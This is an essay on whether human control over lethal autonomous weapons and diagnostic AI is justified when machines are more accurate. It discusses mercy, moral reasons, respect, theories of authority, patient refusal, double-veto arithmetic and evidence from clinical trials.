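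Shany and Shereshevsky also set a standard that is easy to meet. They conclude that programs that recommend targets for a human to approve leave human agency intact, even if soldiers feel pressure to accept the recommendations, because the soldiers can still formally refuse. An officer who approved 1,000 targets out of 1,000 would apparently pass. But the freedom to refuse can justify deaths only if people sometimes use it. Otherwise the requirement might protect nobody, and the enemy would be hoping for something that never happens.

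The legal argument is still tentative. Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule in the law of war that requires human control. They think interpreters could derive one from the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" in cases that specific rules don't cover. They see more promise in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, raised doubts about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It advised states not to use them unless they had first established that their use respects the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that states may not accept a duty of human control on this basis, and that dramatically better performance by machines could override their objection.

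### Counting cruelty as well as mercy

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller insists on counting soldiers' freedom to be cruel as well as their freedom to show mercy. On cruelty, he cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 conflicts in which attackers were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. On mercy, he cites a figure from the Vietnam War that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. Because this is a share of soldiers and not of opportunities to shoot, it doesn't show how often the 90% held back, and the other 10% may have been frightened or badly placed. Still, it gives no reason to think that mercy is common.

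Basing the argument on choice instead of compassion doesn't avoid this reply, because whims can be vicious too. Shany and Shereshevsky could fairly answer that they value only the freedom to be kinder than the law requires, not the freedom to break it. But an army can't deploy soldiers who have only the first freedom.

Mercy towards an enemy can also harm other people. Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, who spotted a German soldier enjoying the spring weather and decided to scare him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because the Germans would now know where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man may have gone on to murder prisoners, and that an army that spared its enemies often enough would lose, which would be a disaster if it were defending its country. Leveringhaus grants that mercy may be out of place towards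 a militia about to commit a massacre, but doesn't expect it to harm armies much in general.

Engineers could also program a machine to show mercy, for example by not firing at people who are bathing or half-dressed. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that such restraint would weaken their argument, but point out that the machine would still be following a script. That seems unlikely to matter to Orwell's runner, since a rule would have spared him reliably, whereas his life actually depended on Orwell's mood. Their better point is that few states seem to be planning such machines. An army that wants to win has little reason to program in more mercy than the law requires, while human soldiers bring some of their own even if the army doesn't want it.

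Soldiers can also refuse to commit atrocities. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller quotes, argue that a machine without moral judgement can't resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller replies that engineers could program the machine not to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, and that soldiers seem far more likely to obey unlawful orders than to refuse them. But that rule protects civilians only while the people in command can't remove it. Arkin's design would require two keys to change the basic rules, which might stop a rogue officer but not a determined government.

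### Who gains from mercy and who gains from accuracy

Mercy mainly helps enemy fighters, while accuracy mainly helps civilians. The law already forbids soldiers to target civilians, so the people they can choose to spare are mainly fighters. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the share in Afghanistan at 50%. Compassion does little to prevent these deaths, because the soldier sincerely believes the civilian is a fighter.

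Commanders may call off a lawful, proportionate attack because they think it would still kill too many children. This may be the most valuable kind of mercy in war. But the premise that the machine causes fewer wrongful deaths already accounts for it, because every strike that commanders call off improves the human record the machine has to beat. Mercy is therefore a separate reason for human control only when it spares people whose deaths would not have been wrongful.

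Suppose that soldiers fighting over a town kill 200 enemy fighters and 10 civilians in a month, and spare 20 fighters they could lawfully have shot. Machines would kill all 220 fighters but only 6 civilians. The machines would therefore cause more deaths in total, 226 rather than 210. But if killing the fighters is not wrongful, the machines would cause 4 fewer wrongful deaths.

Whether it is wrongful depends on what the fighters are doing there. If they are defending their town against an aggressor, they have arguably done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The soldiers' mercy then prevents 20 wrongful deaths at the cost of 4, which makes the soldiers the more accurate decider after all. Human authority doesn't have to outweigh accuracy in that case, because the two point the same way. (The aggressor would do better still to go home.)

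The case is harder when the army's cause is just and the fighters have lost their right not to be killed by attacking others. Sparing them is generous, but civilians bear the harm. Soldiers owe civilians protection from avoidable mistakes but have no duty to give enemy fighters a lucky escape. Some of the 20 spared fighters will also go back to fighting. If a quarter of the 20 each kill one more person, the soldiers' lead in the simple count shrinks from 16 lives to 11.

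A fighter's life still has value when killing him would be permissible, so the number of fighters spared could matter. Letting 4 civilians die to spare 2,000 reluctant conscripts looks quite different from letting 4 die to spare 20. But Heller's evidence gives no reason to expect mercy on that scale, and an army could keep much of the machine's accuracy and the soldier's mercy by having a soldier confirm each target the machine picked. So mercy to enemy fighters is a good reason to keep a human who can hold fire, but not to let a less accurate human choose the targets.

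The civilians would presumably choose the machines if asked, and one might take their answer to settle the matter. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow objects that such consent is in many ways coerced, because the army is telling people to accept one danger or face a worse one. This is a good reason not to treat their answer as permission to fight in their town. But if the army is coming anyway, their answer still shows which danger they would rather face.

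### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser published their main objection to autonomous weapons in 2015. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper that rejects their view, they hold that moral reasoning is "not codifiable" and that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons. This objection doesn't depend on soldiers being merciful.

Moral reasoning is uncodifiable if nobody can reduce it to a set of rules. Almost any moral rule has exceptions, and it takes judgement to recognise them. "Don't shoot people who are running away" is a good rule, but there is an exception when the person running is about to set off a bomb in the next street. If machines can only follow rules, they will get some of these cases wrong.

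This worry is serious for a machine like Arkin's, which would apply rules its designers had written. But it is a worry about mistakes, so anyone who grants that the machine makes fewer serious mistakes has set it aside. Machines can also learn from examples, so engineers no longer have to write down every rule. The claim holds only if a machine that gets the answer right still lacks something because it hasn't judged anything. That leads to the claim about reasons.

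Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare autonomous weapons to two kinds of soldier. The first joins up because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members, though he is careful to shoot only lawful targets. Many people would still not want him in the army. The second feels nothing about killing and would shoot anybody the rules allowed, which is disturbing in a similar way. In their view, a machine doesn't act for reasons, so however good its results, it doesn't kill a man because he threatens innocent people.

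The bigot makes us uneasy partly because we fear what he will do when nobody is watching, and that fear doesn't apply to a machine with a reliably better record. The soldier without feelings is more like the machine, but he fails to care about something a person ought to care about. A machine doesn't fail in this way, because it has no obligation to care.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a killing's permissibility depends on the killer's reasons. Leveringhaus describes two traditions. One, derived from Thomas Aquinas, focuses on the killer's intentions. The other focuses on whether the target has become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, a bigot who shoots a man to stop him murdering a child may have a rotten character but doesn't wrong the man, and a machine that shot the man wouldn't wrong him either.

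Heller, like Wood, insists that the machine is a weapon, not a soldier. It carries out targeting rules that humans chose before they switched it on, so the decision to kill is theirs, and presumably the reasons are too. He adds that armies have long attacked targets they couldn't individually identify. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can hunt for any submarine within range, and soldiers have fired into areas where they only suspected the enemy was hiding.

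Heller's reply is stronger for a torpedo at sea than for a weapon at the checkpoint. An officer who launches a torpedo in waters where only enemy submarines operate has a reason to attack that applies to every target it could find. At the checkpoint, one car carries a bomb and the next carries a family, so the reason for shooting has to be specific to the car. The people who wrote the rules know what a car bomb generally looks like, but they don't know that this car exists. If it matters that someone has a reason for killing this particular person, judgements made in advance don't fully provide one.

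Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede, in a passage Heller quotes, that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" their objection. That machine would save nine in every ten victims, while the checkpoint machine would save four in ten, and there is no obvious way to weigh lives against right reasons. An army that kept its soldiers at the checkpoint on these grounds would have to explain to the families of the dead why a killer's reasons were worth more than their relatives' lives, and it is hard to imagine an explanation they should accept.

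### The comparison with driverless cars

If it is wrong to let a machine without moral reasons decide who dies, it may also be wrong to let one drive. A driverless car whose brakes fail may have to hit one of two pedestrians, and it can't have a moral reason for sparing either. Yet few people would accept more road deaths just so that a human could have a moral reason for that choice. Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but he and Mark Howard have argued that it will be wrong for people to keep driving once driverless cars put others at less risk than human drivers do.

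Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can point to a difference in purpose. In a passage that Heller quotes, they describe an autonomous weapon as something made "to make decisions about who should live or die". A car is made to get people to work, and only rarely and by accident has to choose between victims. This difference is real, but it limits the objection mainly to weapons aimed at people, because guns that shoot down missiles and diagnostic programs aren't made to choose victims either.

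Even there, the comparison with cars has some force for the innocent driver at the checkpoint. Nobody wants to kill him, and he has done nothing to give anyone a good reason to. He needs to get past the checkpoint alive, just as he needs to get past the other traffic alive.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's own objection in *Robots and Respect* draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that people must treat even their enemies as persons. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him as a subject, and that he should be able to recognise it as a response to him. Shooting a man who is shooting at you can meet this condition, but killing his child to frighten him into surrender can't. Sparrow sees the rule against attacking civilians as a form of the same respect, because it requires attackers to consider who someone is before they kill him. When a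 machine picks the target, nobody seems to have considered who he is.

Sparrow recognises that the objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If it is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the people who die and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine also kills whoever steps on it, though Sparrow notes that people are uneasy about landmines too. He also finds it odd for supporters to praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions and then call it a mere tool. This tension is related to his earlier argument that nobody may be responsible for what such weapons do. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons now in development probably have no agency.

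Sparrow therefore turns to what sending a robot to kill people expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes the soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt. Societies differ much more over what counts as mutilation than over the duty to respect the dead. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people also shows contempt, because it treats them like vermin, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. He concedes that the case is "(much) weaker" than critics might like, because it depends on what people currently regard as respectful, but he still considers it strong enough to support a ban.

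The comparison with corpses leaves out the main difficulty, which is that more people die if humans stay at the checkpoint. Armies can stop mutilating the dead without anyone else dying. Keeping humans at the checkpoint could also express to the people who live nearby that the army cares more about how it kills its enemies than about whether it kills civilians. The survey is also hard to interpret, because people who expect robots to shoot children by mistake have a reason to hate them that is unrelated to respect. A better survey would tell people that the robot makes fewer mistakes and then ask whether they still object.

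The targets might not share Sparrow's view either. Heller points out that someone under distant fire can't tell whether a human or a machine launched the missile. In a face-to-face encounter, some people might prefer the machine, because it wouldn't be killing them out of racial hatred or, as MacIntosh suggests, ignoring pleas it could have answered. Other critics don't think any results could settle the question. Heller quotes Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, who write that no technological improvement could override the objection from dignity. He replies that nobody can rebut a view like this, only accept or reject its premises.

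Sparrow has another argument that doesn't depend on convention. If a soldier carelessly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, the fact that other soldiers kill three doesn't excuse him. Each civilian has a claim to proper care, so Sparrow doubts that an army can justify using a machine just by showing that it does better than the average soldier. He is right that a better average doesn't excuse carelessness. But the same standard applies to an army that sends soldiers when it knows they will make more mistakes than the machine. If it is going to send one or the other, proper care for civilians seems to require the safer one.

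### What an opaque diagnosis takes from a patient

These arguments don't carry over easily to medicine. Diagnosis doesn't call for mercy, and a patient cares more about whether a diagnosis is right than about the motives behind it. The closest counterpart is the objection that an opaque tool compromises proper care even when it is reliable, because doctors owe patients an explanation as well as a correct result. The American Medical Association's code of ethics, for example, entitles patients to answers to their questions about their health and treatment. A doctor who knows only that the computer found cancer may be unable to answer many of those questions.

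Explanations can help a patient who doubts an upsetting diagnosis to accept it, and there is evidence that patients keep to a treatment better when their doctors answer all their questions. Explanations also help patients choose between treatments. A program might rank one treatment first because it offers the most years of life, although the patient would refuse it for fear of brain fog or losing sexual function. A doctor who doesn't know the basis for the ranking may not notice the conflict.

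Some of these benefits affect survival, so anyone who favours the more accurate decider has to count them. Suppose 100 patients have a certain cancer. A doctor finds 90 of them and explains the diagnosis well enough that 90% complete treatment, or 81 people. An opaque tool finds 94, but only 85% complete treatment, or about 80 people, so the tool is slightly worse for patients despite being better at diagnosis. If 88% of the patients it found completed treatment, the total would be about 83, and the tool would be better for patients than the doctor.

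The objection has two exceptions. A doctor can use an opaque tool to catch things that she can then confirm for herself, as a writer uses a spellchecker. She can also rely on it if the patient is so ill that there is little to lose. The difficult case is when a reliable tool reports a tumour in a patient who seems fairly well, and the doctor can't see it even on a second look. On this view, she may keep advising the patient on her own judgement, or explain the disagreement and let the patient decide.

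Using an opaque program has been compared to prescribing lithium, since doctors still can't fully explain why lithium steadies people's moods. Defenders of the objection answer that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient count in its favour. With an opaque program, the doctor may not know which facts affected the result. This is a real difference, though good trials of the program would reduce it.

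The doctor can also explain a great deal without understanding the program. If a biopsy confirms the tumour, she can describe the disease, the possible treatments and their side effects. She can't explain why the program flagged the scan, but that might not matter much to a patient whose cancer it caught early.

In war, the fighter who hopes for mercy and the civilian who needs accuracy are different people. In medicine, the same patient might gain a more accurate diagnosis and lose an explanation. If that patient would rather have the tumour found than have the finding explained, a doctor who rejects the tool out of respect for the patient's dignity is ignoring what the patient wants.

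## Whether greater accuracy gives a right to decide

Most objections so far concern what an army owes its targets or a doctor owes a patient. Human authority can also rest on the position of the person who decides. The army put an officer in charge of the checkpoint, and it isn't obvious that she should lose that position because a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than her soldiers do.

### Knowing better and being in charge

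In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that people who know what should be done may therefore tell others to do it. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. A surgeon who is right about a patient's heart does not have this power over the patient, and may operate mainly because the patient has consented.

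In *On Bosses* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate about rule by experts, Estlund wrote that there can be legitimate bosses, but that expertise alone doesn't make someone a boss, because the people who would have to obey may reasonably doubt who the experts are. Even if the pope has a direct line to God, he argues, atheists needn't accept coercion based on Catholic doctrine. He would disregard objections from people who think their race should rule, but he thinks a mistaken objection can still count if it comes from a reasonable point of view.

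This argument is weaker against a machine with a good test record. Reasonable people should find it easier to agree on which of two deciders killed fewer innocent people in a fair test than on whose politics are wisest. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that people who can't make shoes can still tell whether a shoe fits, and that people with different views of medicine can agree on a doctor's success rate. Moral expertise is harder to check, because anyone reviewing a record of moral decisions can judge it only by their own moral views. The checkpoint requires both a factual judgement about whether a car carries a bomb and a moral judgement about how sure to be before firing. A driver could therefore accept the test results and still reject the threshold that the machine's makers chose.

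Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. If a jury wrongly acquits someone after a proper trial, other people have a duty not to punish the defendant themselves, even if they know better than the jury. They would have no such duty if the jury had tossed a coin. The verdict binds them partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, even though some other procedure might reach it more often.

A defender of human authority could likewise argue that the officer's decision might stand even when a machine would have made a better one. But Estlund defends democracy as the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all reasonable points of view. If the machine were also acceptable to all of them, his standard would favour it, so the defender still has to name a reasonable objection to the machine.

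The philosopher Jason Brennan replied to Estlund by focusing on the people whom experts would replace. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his work, Brennan argues that states should not let uninformed and irrational people vote. On this view, incompetence can disqualify someone from holding power over others, whether or not competence entitles anyone else to it. The case against using the soldiers at the checkpoint has a similar structure, but the soldiers may not be incompetent. Soldiers who make 10 fatal mistakes per 1,000 decisions may be quite competent at a very hard job, even if the machine is more accurate, and they are within the tolerance level if it is set at 12. The reason not to use them is that the drivers have a claim not to face an avoidable risk, and the army can meet that claim without giving the machine any right to command.

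### Raz's view of authority as a service

On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory, knowing better can sometimes make someone an authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz calls his theory the service conception because an authority has to help people act on the reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions: people must do better by following the authority than by relying on their own assessment; acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself; and the authority's commands must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to those people.

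A legitimate command also replaces some of the reasoning people would otherwise do themselves. An officer who treats the machine's output as one more piece of evidence and weighs everything again may make the mistakes the machine would have prevented.

Viehoff gives an example in which a passenger on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation but can direct another passenger to do it. The helper ought to follow the directions because the doctor gives them, but this is true only because the helper already has a duty to try to save the dying passenger. The defibrillators in many airports do part of the doctor's job by analysing the heart's rhythm and telling the user whether to give a shock. A bystander who ignored the device and let someone die would wrong the person who died, not the device, and nobody would say the device had authority over the bystander.

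The checkpoint machine may not meet Raz's third condition, because it probably does not attempt to weigh anyone's reasons. It would then not be an authority in Raz's sense, but the officer could still have a duty to rely on it. Raz compares following an authority to taking advice or using technical devices. He thinks people remain self-reliant in each case, because their own judgement leads them to rely on something else.

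Viehoff explains that for that judgement to be good enough, someone must be able to identify the expert more reliably than they can settle the matter themselves. Otherwise they gain nothing from following the expert. Suppose a doctor misses 10 cancers per 1,000 scans. She can follow one of two programs, one missing 6 and the other 20, but has no test results to show which is better. Following a program helps her patients only if her chance of picking the better one is above about 71%. If the hospital tests both and installs the better one, she can benefit from it without having to choose or knowing what makes it good, much as a child can benefit from obeying a parent.

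A doctor might also have access to good trials but not believe them, or never read them. Kirby finds support in Raz's writings both for and against the view that an authority can be legitimate over people who don't believe it is. Viehoff requires only that people be able to identify the expert, whether or not they do. His version suits the duty to use the more accurate decider better, because if belief were required, a radiologist could escape the duty by not reading the trials.

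Raz bases his exception for matters that people should decide for themselves on the value of autonomy, by which he means people's ability to shape their own lives through their choices. Viehoff mentions romance as an example. Even if a program predicted happy marriages better than couples did, nobody would have a duty to marry the person it picked. Deciding whether to go through chemotherapy for a few more months of life is similar, because the answer depends on what the patient wants from those months.

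Whether to shoot a driver is a different kind of choice. The officer has a personal stake in it, since she will have to live with having killed someone. But if she wants to avoid killing innocent people, she has a reason to want the more accurate judgement. She could also keep the freedom not to shoot without claiming a right to shoot when the machine's better evidence is against shooting.

### What is left for the human to decide

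A duty to use the better judgement limits how people may use their authority, but doesn't transfer it to anyone else. A ship's captain who must listen to storm warnings still commands the ship. Ehrenberg (2020), in *Medical complicity and the legitimacy of practical authority*, distinguishes being "an authority", as a doctor is on disease, from being "in authority", as a military commander is. Expertise can help to justify a position of command, but it isn't the same thing. The checkpoint machine is at most an authority on car bombs, while the officer remains in authority over the checkpoint.

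A checkpoint officer's authority comes from her office, so a private with sharper eyesight doesn't outrank her. But Viehoff accepts that the people who design offices may take expertise into account. An army could therefore order its checkpoint officers to follow the machine, and the order's authority would come from the army, not from the machine.

Ehrenberg defines medical complicity as a doctor's compliance with a lawful government demand to act against her best medical judgement. Some radiologists might feel that they were in a similar position if their hospital ordered them to follow a more accurate program. Much of this conflict may disappear, though, because a radiologist's best judgement should already take the program's record into account. If she sees nothing on a scan but knows that the program is usually right when it flags a tumour she can't see, she has good grounds to think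 that there is a tumour.

Still, if the officer must follow the machine every time, her authority looks hollow. In Hohfeld's terms, she keeps the power to give orders that her soldiers must obey, but loses the privilege of basing them on her own opinion. How much authority she has left depends partly on her working conditions. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* requires that clinicians have enough information and opportunity to understand a decision made with AI, and be able to intervene and reverse it. An officer who sees only a green light and has two seconds to respond lacks both the information and the opportunity. An officer who can see the camera feed, knows that the machine mistakes farm tools for rifles, and can stop it from firing has real authority, even if she uses it only five times a year.

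She may reasonably regret losing the rest. But the army didn't give her authority over the drivers for her own benefit, so that regret can't justify the extra wrongful deaths.

A more serious worry is who gains power when officers lose it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that new power over people is justified only if it serves good aims, the right people hold it, and they use it through proper procedures. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret algorithm that informs decisions in the United States about whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of places by telling the engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Before such software, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts. Similarly, whoever sets the probability at which the checkpoint machine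 fires affects every driver on every road where the army installs it.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar says the goal should be to prevent anyone from deploying all-powerful AI systems, not to align them with human interests. He thinks that even if such systems could govern well, they very likely couldn't do so with proper authority.

That is a good reason not to let machines govern, but a weaker reason to keep soldiers at the checkpoint. Drivers in an occupied country never authorised the soldiers either, and a soldier's private sense of when to shoot is at least as hard to inspect as a program. Lazar also thinks people must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. Officials who had to defend the machine's threshold in public would come closer to meeting that requirement than a soldier who decides alone.

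### One's own risk and other people's

Raz's exception is strongest when people decide about risks to themselves. The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a patient's right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They appeal to the bias and opacity of AI systems, to rational concerns about their effects on society, and to the doctor's role in helping patients work out what they want. A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), accepts the right but argues that it shouldn't depend on whether the patient's reasons are rational, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

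The reply seems correct, since a competent patient can already refuse surgery for a foolish reason. If doctors miss 10 cancers per 1,000 patients and a program misses 6, a patient who refuses the program raises her own risk of a missed cancer by 4 in 1,000. She may also have a good reason to refuse, such as that the program's makers barely tested it on the group she belongs to. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug says that patients differ in how much weight they give to accuracy, bias and the part that AI plays in their care.

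The legal position is less clear. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, patients in Britain's National Health Service can refuse treatment because they distrust the AI behind it. They may not be able to stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples, because professionals traditionally decide how to process samples. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

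A refusal can also affect other people. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, think that hospitals should honour a patient's refusal to have a language model used in her care where this is safe and feasible, but doubt that patients are generally entitled to a separate service without one. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out, however, that the right to refuse means little if there is no reasonable alternative.

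Suppose a radiologist can read 12 scans an hour with a program and 8 without it. Each hour spent on patients who refuse the program then leaves 4 others waiting. A hospital could reasonably offer the slower service to a few patients and stop when the delays became dangerous. A second opinion might be a safeguard that delays other patients less. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should have a right to one, but that it needn't come from a doctor. Presumably a different program could provide it, though that wouldn't help a patient who objects to any use of AI.

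Some refusals put someone other than the person refusing at risk. A parent who rejects the program on a child's behalf endangers the child, and a man who refuses a more accurate tuberculosis test may infect other people.

Doctors can't claim a patient's right as their own. If the patient would accept the program but the radiologist prefers to work without it, the radiologist is risking someone else's life. Likewise, a commander can accept danger for herself, for instance by walking up to a suspicious car, but not for the driver. If civilians have the right to the safer weapon that Cantrell describes, only they can waive it.

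A checkpoint could have two lanes, one guarded by soldiers and the other by the machine, with a sign showing the record of each. A driver alone in the car who chose the soldiers would be like the patient who refuses the program, and the army should probably respect that choice. But a commander who closed the machine's lane because she sincerely believed in human judgement would still impose the extra risk on every driver, including those who would have chosen the machine.

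### Requiring the human and the machine to agree

Armies could allow an attack only if both a human and a machine approve the target, so they don't have to choose between the two. Each would have a veto, and the human would still decide whether to go ahead with each attack the machine approved.

Suppose there are 100 possible targets, 10 of them unlawful. Working alone, the human would wrongly approve 4 of those 10 and the machine 2. If the human reviews the machine's approvals and their errors are independent, the human will approve 40% of the machine's 2 mistakes, leaving 0.8 unlawful attacks on average. But if the machine's errors all fall among the human's, perhaps because both mistake a rake for a rifle, the human catches neither and 2 unlawful attacks go ahead.

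The double veto therefore never allows more than the machine's 2 unlawful attacks, even if the human becomes lazy and approves everything. It is at least as safe as the machine alone for people whom the army might wrongly attack, so someone who cares only about wrongful attacks has no reason to object to it. It also keeps a human decision before every shot.

But the double veto also prevents lawful attacks. Suppose the human and the machine would each wrongly reject 9 of the 90 lawful targets, so that either alone would approve 81. If these errors are independent too, they jointly approve only about 73. Compared with the machine alone, the double veto prevents 1.2 unlawful attacks and about 8 lawful ones. If each unlawful attack would kill 3 civilians, the double veto spares 3.6 civilians on average. But more innocent people die overall if the 8 enemy targets left alone kill 4 or more in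 total.

If the human wrongly approves every attack that the machine wrongly approves, adding a human veto prevents none of the machine's unlawful attacks. If the human also rejects some lawful attacks that the machine would approve, the army gives up those attacks without preventing any unlawful ones. Sometimes it can strike the same target an hour later and lose little by waiting, but a gunman who is already shooting hostages could kill more of them in that hour.

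The double veto also reduces the officer's authority, because she can stop an attack but can't start one that the machine rejects. The army could restore that authority by letting her overrule the machine's veto. With independent errors, the machine blocks 3.2 of her 4 mistaken approvals on average. If she overrules a quarter of those vetoes, unlawful attacks rise from 0.8 to 1.6, which is still fewer than the machine makes alone. If she overrules half, they rise to 2.4, and civilians would be safer if the machine decided alone. How much freedom she should have to overrule it therefore depends on how human-machine teams perform in practice. Her power to hold fire is easier to defend, since it can't cause an unlawful attack.

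A double veto works less well in medicine, where doctors have no equivalent of holding fire. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 have cancer. A doctor would miss 2 of the cancers and a program would miss 1, and their errors are independent. If the hospital investigates only people whom both flag, it misses 2.8 cancers on average, more than either would miss alone. If it investigates everyone whom either flags, it misses 0.2. But if each wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy people, the hospital then investigates about 97 of them, compared with about 50 if it relied on either alone.

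That may be a good trade if the next step is another scan, but not if it is surgery to remove a piece of brain tissue. A hospital could let either the doctor or the program order a cheap, harmless test, and ask for stronger evidence before anything dangerous. This will often be enough, but it won't help if the doctor and the program disagree about a patient who may need surgery within the hour, because either operating or waiting could kill the patient. If the patient is conscious and able to choose, the decision should be the patient's, since nobody else is taking the risk.

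## How strong the evidence of greater accuracy is

The examples so far have assumed that a machine makes 6 fatal mistakes where humans make 10. Evidence of a gap like that is good for a few narrow medical tasks, fairly good for driving, and almost non-existent for weapons. A machine that outperforms doctors when it works alone can lose much of that advantage when a doctor makes the final decision, so it also matters which arrangement researchers tested.

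### Trials with real patients

The best medical evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports its final results. Researchers assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program sorted the scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

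Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had 98.5% of women without cancer correctly cleared. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, but the result was enough to show that AI had not made screening much worse.

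*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an earlier analysis of the same trial, which found that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while doing 44% less reading. So AI led to 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so we don't yet know how many lives the program saves.

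The program also never diagnosed anyone alone in MASAI, so the trial supports a duty to give radiologists the program, not a duty to replace them. Sánchez describes one trial of a system that did work alone, checking for diabetic eye disease. Among 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. Both results met minimum targets set in advance, but that doesn't show that the system was more accurate than an eye doctor.

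Results are less encouraging for programs that advise on illness in general. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from a language model. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers, however, rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Most patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in decisions may be hard to see in their health two weeks later.

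### Tests on old scans and written cases

Researchers can compare a machine with doctors without endangering anyone by using cases whose outcome they already know. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's program on the mammograms of 115,973 British women and checked who developed cancer over the next 39 months. The program flagged 54.1% of the women who had or developed cancer, while the first radiologist or other specialist to read the scan had flagged 43.7%. It correctly cleared slightly fewer of the healthy women, 94.3% compared with 95.2%. This is strong evidence that the program detects signs of cancer that people miss, although many of the authors work for Google and no patient's care depended on the result.

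The most dramatic figures come from written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a language model simulates a panel of five doctors. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or system reads a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and names the disease. MAI-DxO was right in up to 85.5% of cases. The 21 experienced doctors who tried 56 of the cases averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%.

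The doctors were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In real life they would have looked things up or referred many of these patients to a specialist. None of the patients was healthy, so the test couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a rare disease in someone who only had a cold. The test does show that a machine can far outperform an unaided generalist on very hard cases. That would matter in a remote clinic with no specialist to call, but it is weak evidence about routine cases.

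*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models, now well out of date, on 2,133 written cases. Together the five models did better than 85% of the doctors. But when a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor had included it 30% to 38% of the time. Because doctors and models made different mistakes, groups containing both were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models.

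However, the accuracy of these mixed groups doesn't support a human right to decide. The doctors never saw the models' answers, and a formula combined everyone's lists, giving more weight to sources that had done well on other cases. The doctors improved the result by contributing diagnoses, but they had no power to overrule anyone.

### What happens when a human has the last word

In most real arrangements, a person sees the machine's answer and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, nearly all of which worked this way. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the human or the machine alone.

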